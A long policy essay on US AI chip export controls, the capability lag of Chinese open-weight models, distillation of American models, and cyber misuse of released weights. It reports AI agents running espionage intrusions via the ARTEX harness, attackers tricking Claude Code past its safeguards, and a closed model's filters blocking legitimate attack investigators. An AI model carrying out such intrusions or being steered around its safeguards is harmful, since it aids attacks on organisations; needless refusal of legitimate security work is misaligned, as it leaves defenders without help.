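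Congress may tighten the controls itself. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, though the House passed its version of the bill without a similar ban. In January, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for another bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences.

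### The critics' case

Critics have argued since the month R1 was released that the controls were helping Chinese AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were learning to do more with fewer chips. Allen replies that every AI company already had a large financial incentive to save computing power, and that Liang's hedge fund was obsessed with efficiency before any controls existed.

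The claim in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) that American policies "forced Chinese AI companies into the open-source, low-cost model" matters more for safety. The paper attributes the shift partly to the fact that publishing the weights let foreign cloud companies serve users for them. "Forced" is too strong, since Zhipu was offering researchers its weights before the first controls. But the controls could still have made open release more common.

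Suppose a Chinese company with all the chips it wanted would develop a model with a dangerous capability in January 2027, keep it closed for a year to make money from it, and then publish the weights. Chip controls delay the model until July 2027. By then the company is behind its American rivals and has too few chips to serve many customers, so it publishes the weights immediately. The public gets the model six months earlier than it would have without the controls, because they added six months to the development time (T) but removed the twelve-month wait before publication (H).

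Nobody knows how often real companies would behave this way. Yang Zhilin's remark that laggards are the ones who publish and Alibaba's decision to keep its latest flagship model closed both suggest that some would. But if the critics are right, one way to stop Chinese developers from publishing dangerous models is to let them take the lead. Few people who worry about a Chinese laboratory losing control of a frontier system would accept that.

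An essay in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. It adds that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures measure use rather than capability. The narrowing gap is a real problem for defenders of the controls, but the essay does not establish that the controls caused it. Allen thinks that without the controls China might already have overtaken the United States, but he can't show that either.

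Critics have a stronger argument when they say that chip controls don't affect models that already exist. If BIS refused every H200 licence tomorrow, R1 and Kimi K3 would work as they do today.

Luong objects that Chinese companies can improve AI by using it in industry. A factory can put an open model into its robots and collect data on how they grip, weld and fail. Its engineers use the data to improve the model, which makes robots worth installing in more factories, and those factories produce more data. Luong calls this the physical loop. It needs far fewer advanced chips than training a frontier model, and Beijing encourages it by letting companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong concludes that American export controls are "not well suited" to this kind of progress, and that even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from gaining advantages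 through its industry.

How much this weakens the case for chip controls depends on their purpose. If Washington wants to preserve American industrial leadership, Luong has found a serious gap. The safety case is weakened less, because data from a million welding robots will not teach a model to find flaws in banking software or design a pathogen. Better robots could still help an army, and factory profits could pay for more chips.

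### From withholding chips to discouraging use

Chip controls cannot recall a published model, so some American officials have tried to reduce the use of Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, and also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security officials considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation blocked all four.

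In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot unveiled K3, Axios reported on 20 July that momentum for a ban was growing again, although its sources thought procurement rules, threats and public pressure were more likely than an outright ban. One source close to the administration said such measures would have a "chilling effect" on Chinese models and the American companies that rely on them. Wang Shouyang's team later used the same phrase in Global Times.

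Axios says that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access to a company's models without a licence. That may exaggerate its effect on downloads, because the list mainly restricts what the listed company can buy and would not remove files from the internet. Luong notes that Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its GLM models. A listing might, however, make lawyers at large companies wary of a model.

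When Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote about creating "regulatory risk" around Chinese models, he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with them. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* presents his post as a recommendation, while SmarterX presents it as a prediction of what the administration would do. The post opens with "I suspect that", which fits a prediction better. Ball retracted the claim after criticism from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026).

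Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because free alternatives discourage companies from investing in frontier AI. His reasons had little to do with amateurs and pathogens. If he is right, people who support chip controls for safety reasons should see some good in open-weight models, since less investment at the frontier would give everyone more time, which is what they wanted from the controls.

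The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for limits on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the limits. Yet OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft in publishing an open letter defending open models, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, the signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because, they argue, defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

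In one example that month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the safety filters of a leading American closed model stopped the company's staff from using it to analyse the attack logs. They used a Chinese open model instead and reconstructed the attack within hours, according to People's Daily. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, but a filter could plausibly block an investigator as if they were an attacker.

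In the letter quoted in the same column, the Silicon Valley start-ups told the government that American developers need continued access to open models from anywhere, and that restrictions would entrench the incumbents. Their point about incumbents is good, since OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the main beneficiaries of a ban.

The administration has so far tried to separate open models from the way Chinese companies make them. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios defends ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but condemns covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert distillation. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (24 July 2026) that some listings seemed certain.

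These measures had not come by November. The White House's AI framework, settled in August, is voluntary and does not restrict published open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist saying that officials are negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. The security agencies issued their public warning in September, but Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes it as a warning about distillation, not about the dangers of using Chinese models.

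The latest idea is to embarrass companies that use Chinese models by making them disclose it. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, says that officials have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to do so on their websites. The government might have to post a notice too, because Reuters had found one of its websites using an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and officials had still stopped short of punishing any Chinese AI company.

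Beyond disclosure, the House committees' report of 20 November recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models would be harder to remove, because a company can rename one and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

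"Proliferation and dependency" need different remedies, although a June report quoted by The Washington Times (2026) treats them as a single route by which Chinese AI threatens the United States. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, it would depend less on Alibaba, and Alibaba might earn a little less from American customers, but a criminal with a copy of GLM would not be affected. Removing Chinese models from a power station protects it against hidden faults in those models, but an attacker can still use one to look for weaknesses in the station's network.

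Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a rule closer to the safety argument. Every model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for the risk of cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could offer it on the American market. This would give a Chinese developer that wants American customers a reason to remove dangerous abilities before publishing a model. A developer uninterested in those customers could publish anyway, and Americans could still download the files.

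## Whether chip controls still hold back the models China releases

The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and on which tasks. This lag doesn't show how well the chip controls work, because nobody knows how far behind the Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip. Defenders of the controls, who stress that the lag still exists after four years, and critics, who stress how short it is, both read too much into it.

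### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 points. By then, the leading open models were Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week in April, scored 159.4.

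Epoch measures the lag in months by taking the best open model available on a given day and finding the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It recalculates the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. This test is generous, and the average lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

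The index points suggest the longer figure too. Epoch has estimated that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag should be worth

15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points

Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, which at that rate takes 8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months to close.

The gap may be even longer than six months. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also warns that American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private benchmarks might overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

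The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses some private tests of its own. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

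p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of each other on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The gap was much larger on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and a long Chinese lag makes the controls look effective. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science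 benchmark. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also point to CAISI's finding that the gap had been widening.

Different tests give different lags for the same model. On Artificial Analysis's index, a popular combination of benchmarks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but judged it similar in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

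*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

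For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months, so the gap had since narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The gap had probably stopped closing, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that it had started to widen again.

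The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that it found the gap between leading American and Chinese models on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. But a percentage gap is hard to interpret, because two good models will get similar scores on an easy test even if their abilities differ widely, as in CAISI's mathematics results.

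### Kimi K3

In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, which cover the parts of a website that visitors see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40 per cent less.

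Moonshot's own results for K3 were more modest than the headlines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's published results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If those numbers are right, K3 was better than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling in the spring, and somewhat worse than Fable 5, which it launched in June. That would put K3 a month or two behind.

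K3 did far worse than the best American models at attacking computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 achieved it on none. In AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

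The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months. They could run only a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score came from the Chrome benchmark alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights, so other laboratories can check the results. These results suggest that the claim that China had erased America's lead was about right for web pages but badly wrong for hacking. Amodei's estimate was about hacking, and K3's results did not refute it.

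The recent Chinese models seem to be useful at work as well as highly ranked. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release.

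K3 was also cheap to use. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models each build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, in an article El Financiero reprinted as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) ("Chinese AI closes the distance"). Most of the sites worked perfectly. K3's cost $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Fable 5's and $4.35 for the one built by OpenAI's budget model. K3's low price may mean that it needs less computing power for the job, but it may also mean that Moonshot accepts a thinner profit.

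By late autumn the Chinese models had fallen further behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 47 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 65, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was 9 points, with the older GLM-5.2 at 51 and Fable 5 at 60. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so part of the increase may come from the new tests, on which Chinese models did worse. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag could grow to nine months.

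### How much computing power the models took

As of 20 October 2026, no published Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the threshold in Beijing's draft export controls. According to Epoch's estimates, reported by ChinaTalk (2026), the largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative.

K3's size makes this surprising, because it has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3. The explanation is that K3, like V3, uses only a small part of itself for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Suppose a model of K3's size used 60 billion parameters per token and learned from 40 trillion tokens (both numbers are made up for illustration). By the 6ND rule, training it would take

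6 × 6 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

If the model used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, training would take 47 times as much compute. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories short of chips often choose designs that use only some of the parameters for each token, and that FLOP counts then make their models look weaker than they are.

A large Chinese company could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the run would take 6,400 chips three months, and several Chinese internet companies have legally received about 10,000 H200s each. Grok 4 would have taken 160,000 chips for the same three months. Besides the final run, a developer needs chips for the experiments that come before it and for serving customers afterwards.

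Liang reportedly complained to his investors about this shortage, which also made Moonshot turn away new subscribers in July. Most recently, Z.ai has pushed back its releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

Chinese companies had been renting many of those chips in other Asian countries. Since Washington tightened the rules in November, data centres in the region have had spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. This suggests Chinese customers had been using much of it. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take more than two years on the roughly 750 chips that a supplier can still provide without a licence.

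China's total is uncertain because nobody outside the trade knows how many chips have been smuggled in. If the number is large, the models of 2025 and 2026 show what Chinese developers can do under controls that smugglers can evade, and stricter enforcement might set them back further.

Chinese chips can partly replace the restricted US ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 could run on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release. Training on Chinese chips is harder. In the article's examples, Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips, and Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips for continued training, which improves an existing model. Neither company trained a frontier model from scratch on Chinese chips alone. DeepSeek is now trying to do without foreign chips and is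 moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

It is unclear how Chinese developers train such capable models with so little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index after about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, scored 147.4 with 86 times as much. Epoch attributes a threefold gain in training efficiency each year to better methods, which would account for only a factor of 1.8 over that period. Perhaps Moonshot's engineers are much better than xAI's, or Epoch's estimates are quite inaccurate. Moonshot may also have used another developer's model to help train its own.

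### The lag nobody can observe

The effect of the controls is the difference between two lags:

effect = lag with the controls − lag without them

Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail by four months, but its data can't show how much of that gap the chip controls cause. If the models would trail by one month without the controls, the controls add three months, or almost 4 points on Epoch's index. If they would trail by four months anyway, the controls add nothing. If they would trail by six, because Chinese engineers with plenty of chips would never have learned to use them so efficiently, the controls have narrowed the gap by two months.

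Comparing the lag before and after the controls is a poor way to measure their effect. Epoch's series begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls. In August 2022, Zhipu's GLM-130B was competing with OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already two years old. The lag has since shrunk a great deal, but other changes explain this better than the controls do. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, Chinese companies put far more money and talent into language models, and they had Meta's published weights to learn from.

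American companies that trail the leader offer a better comparison, since they face no export controls. Grok 4 scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's o3, which was three months older, even though xAI had plenty of chips. So a company can be three months behind for other reasons, such as its training methods or data, and some of the Chinese lag probably has such causes too. But the comparison has a weakness, because if Moonshot can match Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computing power, it might have been in the lead with xAI's chips.

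If two claims in Hugging Face's article are even partly right, the controls hold back this year's models while making later ones a little easier to build. The article agrees with the critics who think scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, and adds that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened. It calls the second only a correlation, and Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

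The controls probably slow Chinese laboratories somewhat. Z.ai's delay, if Reuters is right about it, is the most direct evidence, because the company lost particular chips and its models came out later. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the controls delay Chinese models in general.

The rule on rented chips may help show whether chip controls still hold back Chinese models. The grace period for existing customers ends in mid-February 2027, so models trained under the full rule should start to appear in the middle of that year. If the lag behind American models grows sharply then, defenders of the controls will have their best evidence so far. But other changes could also widen the lag. Several Chinese companies have started to weaken their models' cyber abilities on purpose, which increases the measured lag in cyber. American companies have also made their models harder to distill.

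### Distillation

Developers distil a stronger model by using its answers to teach a weaker one to reason, write code or use tools. These skills might otherwise take expensive trial and error to develop.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting information from its Claude models on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement, as summarised by Lianhe Zaobao, that Chinese companies had been extracting information from American models since at least 2024. The agencies named the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, and said they had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

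People's Daily replied on 16 September that the charge had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter that Washington had politicised. It said American companies also distil Chinese models, citing those companies' own research reports, and alleged a double standard because the practice is called an attack only when Chinese companies do it. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies.

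The technique is the same, and every large developer uses some form of it, but the permissions differ. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on its models' outputs and does not offer those models in China. It is fair to question whether Anthropic should be able to forbid this, since AI companies trained their own models on a great deal of text without the writers' consent. But even if the charge of hypocrisy is justified, how much the Chinese models derive from American ones is a separate, factual question.

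There is little evidence that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 by distilling US models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, which is enough time to refine a model but not to build one. If Z.ai did copy GPT-5.5, the result was much weaker on CAISI's PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

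K3's uneven results are more suggestive of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyber-attacks. American companies' safeguards block many requests for working attacks, so a rival has few good answers to copy, but it can request websites like any other customer and copy those. K3's results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot focused on what customers pay for.

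Some arithmetic shows what distillation can and can't replace. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to about 1,000 tokens, together they would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer still has to build a capable base model from trillions of tokens, and the controls make that harder. But training a model like V3 on the copied answers would take

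6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.6 × 10^10 ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

which is a day's work for about 100 chips. Anthropic has argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale also requires advanced chips. That is true of the base model, but no plausible chip control would stop a company from using 100 chips for a day.

### What each explanation means for denial

If a shortage of chips causes most of Chinese developers' lag, the safety case for denying them chips is fairly strong, because looser controls would let them catch up and tighter ones would hold them back for longer.

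If distillation is keeping the lag short, the chip controls may be working while Chinese developers make up the lost time by training on the outputs of American models, which they get through the American companies' own APIs. Washington would then gain more from better checks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers than from another chip rule. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and The Information has reported that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer that depends on copying will also find it hard to overtake the model it copies, which should somewhat reassure people who fear that a Chinese laboratory will be first to build a system it can't control. The lag does much less to limit public access, because anyone can download the copy once its weights are published, even if that happens six months later.

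Denying China chips looks like a worse policy if Chinese developers keep up mainly through better methods. They would keep those methods after the shortage ended, many of which they publish for others to use. If Chinese models would be four months behind even without the controls, the controls make Nvidia lose a large market without delaying those models.

Each of these explanations is probably partly true, and how much each one matters may change from year to year. The best guess in 2026 is that chip supply limits how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many people they can serve, while distillation and good engineering partly compensate.

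In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China, and that they should keep that lead "as large as possible". A six-month lead gives American companies six months that they could use for safety work, whatever produced it, but only the part of the lead that the controls produced is a reason to keep them.

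The argument also needs a point at which the lead is long enough to start slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, recounts asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough. Nobody Qian asked seemed to have a clear answer.

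## Whether released models put dangerous capabilities in more hands

On cyber tasks, the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. The harm from releasing them depends on how much they add to what people who misuse them could already do. Most of the evidence so far concerns cyberattacks.

### What release takes away

A company that sells access to its model through an API can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate software that screens requests and responses. CAISI calls these model-level and system-level safeguards. Only the model-level safeguards come with downloaded weights, and users can alter them. The developer also cannot monitor people who run downloaded copies, cut off their access or recall the model.

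A company that hosts an open model can screen its customers' requests, but anyone it cuts off can go elsewhere.

A release can remove all these protections and still do little harm, if the people who misuse the model would have done the same damage without it. The usual test is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

The risk without the new model is already well above zero, because a criminal still has older open models, closed models whose safeguards he may get round, ordinary hacking software and his own skill. The release matters if it lets him do something he could not do with these, or do the same things more cheaply or with less chance of getting caught.

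### The Vapor Panda attacks

In October 2026 hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack government bodies and companies, according to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike blames a group with ties to China that it calls Vapor Panda. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike saw a single server direct attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

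The hackers used ARTEX, a free program that iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes as a harness. It gives a language model tools such as a command line and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. The hackers used DeepSeek for most of the work, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person stayed in charge and gave instructions in Mandarin.

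CrowdStrike knows this much because the hackers were careless with their server, which sometimes exposed its files. The company recovered transcripts of what the agents had done, as Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains.

The number of victims is less certain. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts it at about 140, but this includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike confirmed hackers were active in the systems of nine organisations. In early November Bot Mutiny pointed out that nobody had cited confirmation from a government or a victim. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has since provided some, saying that a known Chinese group attacked the Greek foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda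 πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* ("The Chinese Vapor Panda hackers behind the cyberattack on the Foreign Ministry"). CrowdStrike describes a similar intrusion at an unnamed Greek government body.

The AI's clearest contribution was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that hackers typing by hand usually manage up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is about 37 times as many, although an agent can also waste commands much faster than a person can. Meyers said only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. In the Greek case, the operator gave an agent a file from 2022 containing digital keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. A skilled person could have used the same keys. CrowdStrike's report, quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), says agents probably let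 a single operator go after more targets at once than they could by hand.

The campaign is therefore better evidence for AI extending what existing hackers can do than for AI creating new hackers. It also doesn't show that these hackers needed an open-weight model, since ARTEX's documentation suggests that it works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic too. CrowdStrike mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" in its summary, which leaves open whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own API. If they used the API, DeepSeek could have seen their requests and closed their account.

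They could have managed without the API, though. ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. For a model of V3's size, that comes to

1.4 × 10^9 × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, an eight-chip server would need about nine hours, and renting the chips would cost about $145. Neither the developer nor any plausible chip control could stop a group that needs so little hardware.

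### Other recorded attacks

In August the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups had used. But it had obtained scripts and logs showing that they had used DeepSeek in several stages of their attacks, and it named three groups that had used DeepSeek or probably had. The increase may also have other causes, such as new orders from Beijing.

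TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak cyber safeguards. They also want Western models, he said, but getting past those models' safeguards takes much more effort.

Some hacking groups go to the effort of using closed American models. TeamT5 says that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Another firm, CyCraft, found that a company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company had about ten employees and at least four hacking groups as customers, and charged up to 500,000 yuan ($74,000) for its programs. Groups that can afford such a supplier would be dangerous even without DeepSeek.

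Attackers can also combine open and closed models. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign in which hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the tasks that a closed model would restrict, and tricked Claude Code into doing the rest. The open model added more here than in the other cases, because it did the work that the closed model's safeguards were meant to prevent, which made those safeguards less useful.

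Some signs suggest that these tools are reaching less skilled people. CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China with no confirmed link to the state was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August, and one researcher called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. It is unclear which models most of these attackers used. iTnews reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Copies of a model's weights would also keep circulating if its developer tried to withdraw them.

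Criminals do not necessarily use the most capable open model. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack involving Kimi K3, and thought K3 cost too much for hackers to run. A cheaper model with weaker safeguards may do more harm for now.

### What the official tests measured

In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model at the time, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American models.

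CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. One of its cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses the Chrome flaws on which CAISI later tested Kimi K3. The model receives a flawed version of the software together with the patch that repairs it, and earns marks for each stage of a working attack. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult puzzles like those in hacking competitions. The scores are percentages:

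| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | no score | 32 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | closed, selected users | 57.2 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so it measures the danger to people who have not yet installed it. It provides little evidence of whether a model can find a flaw that nobody knows about.

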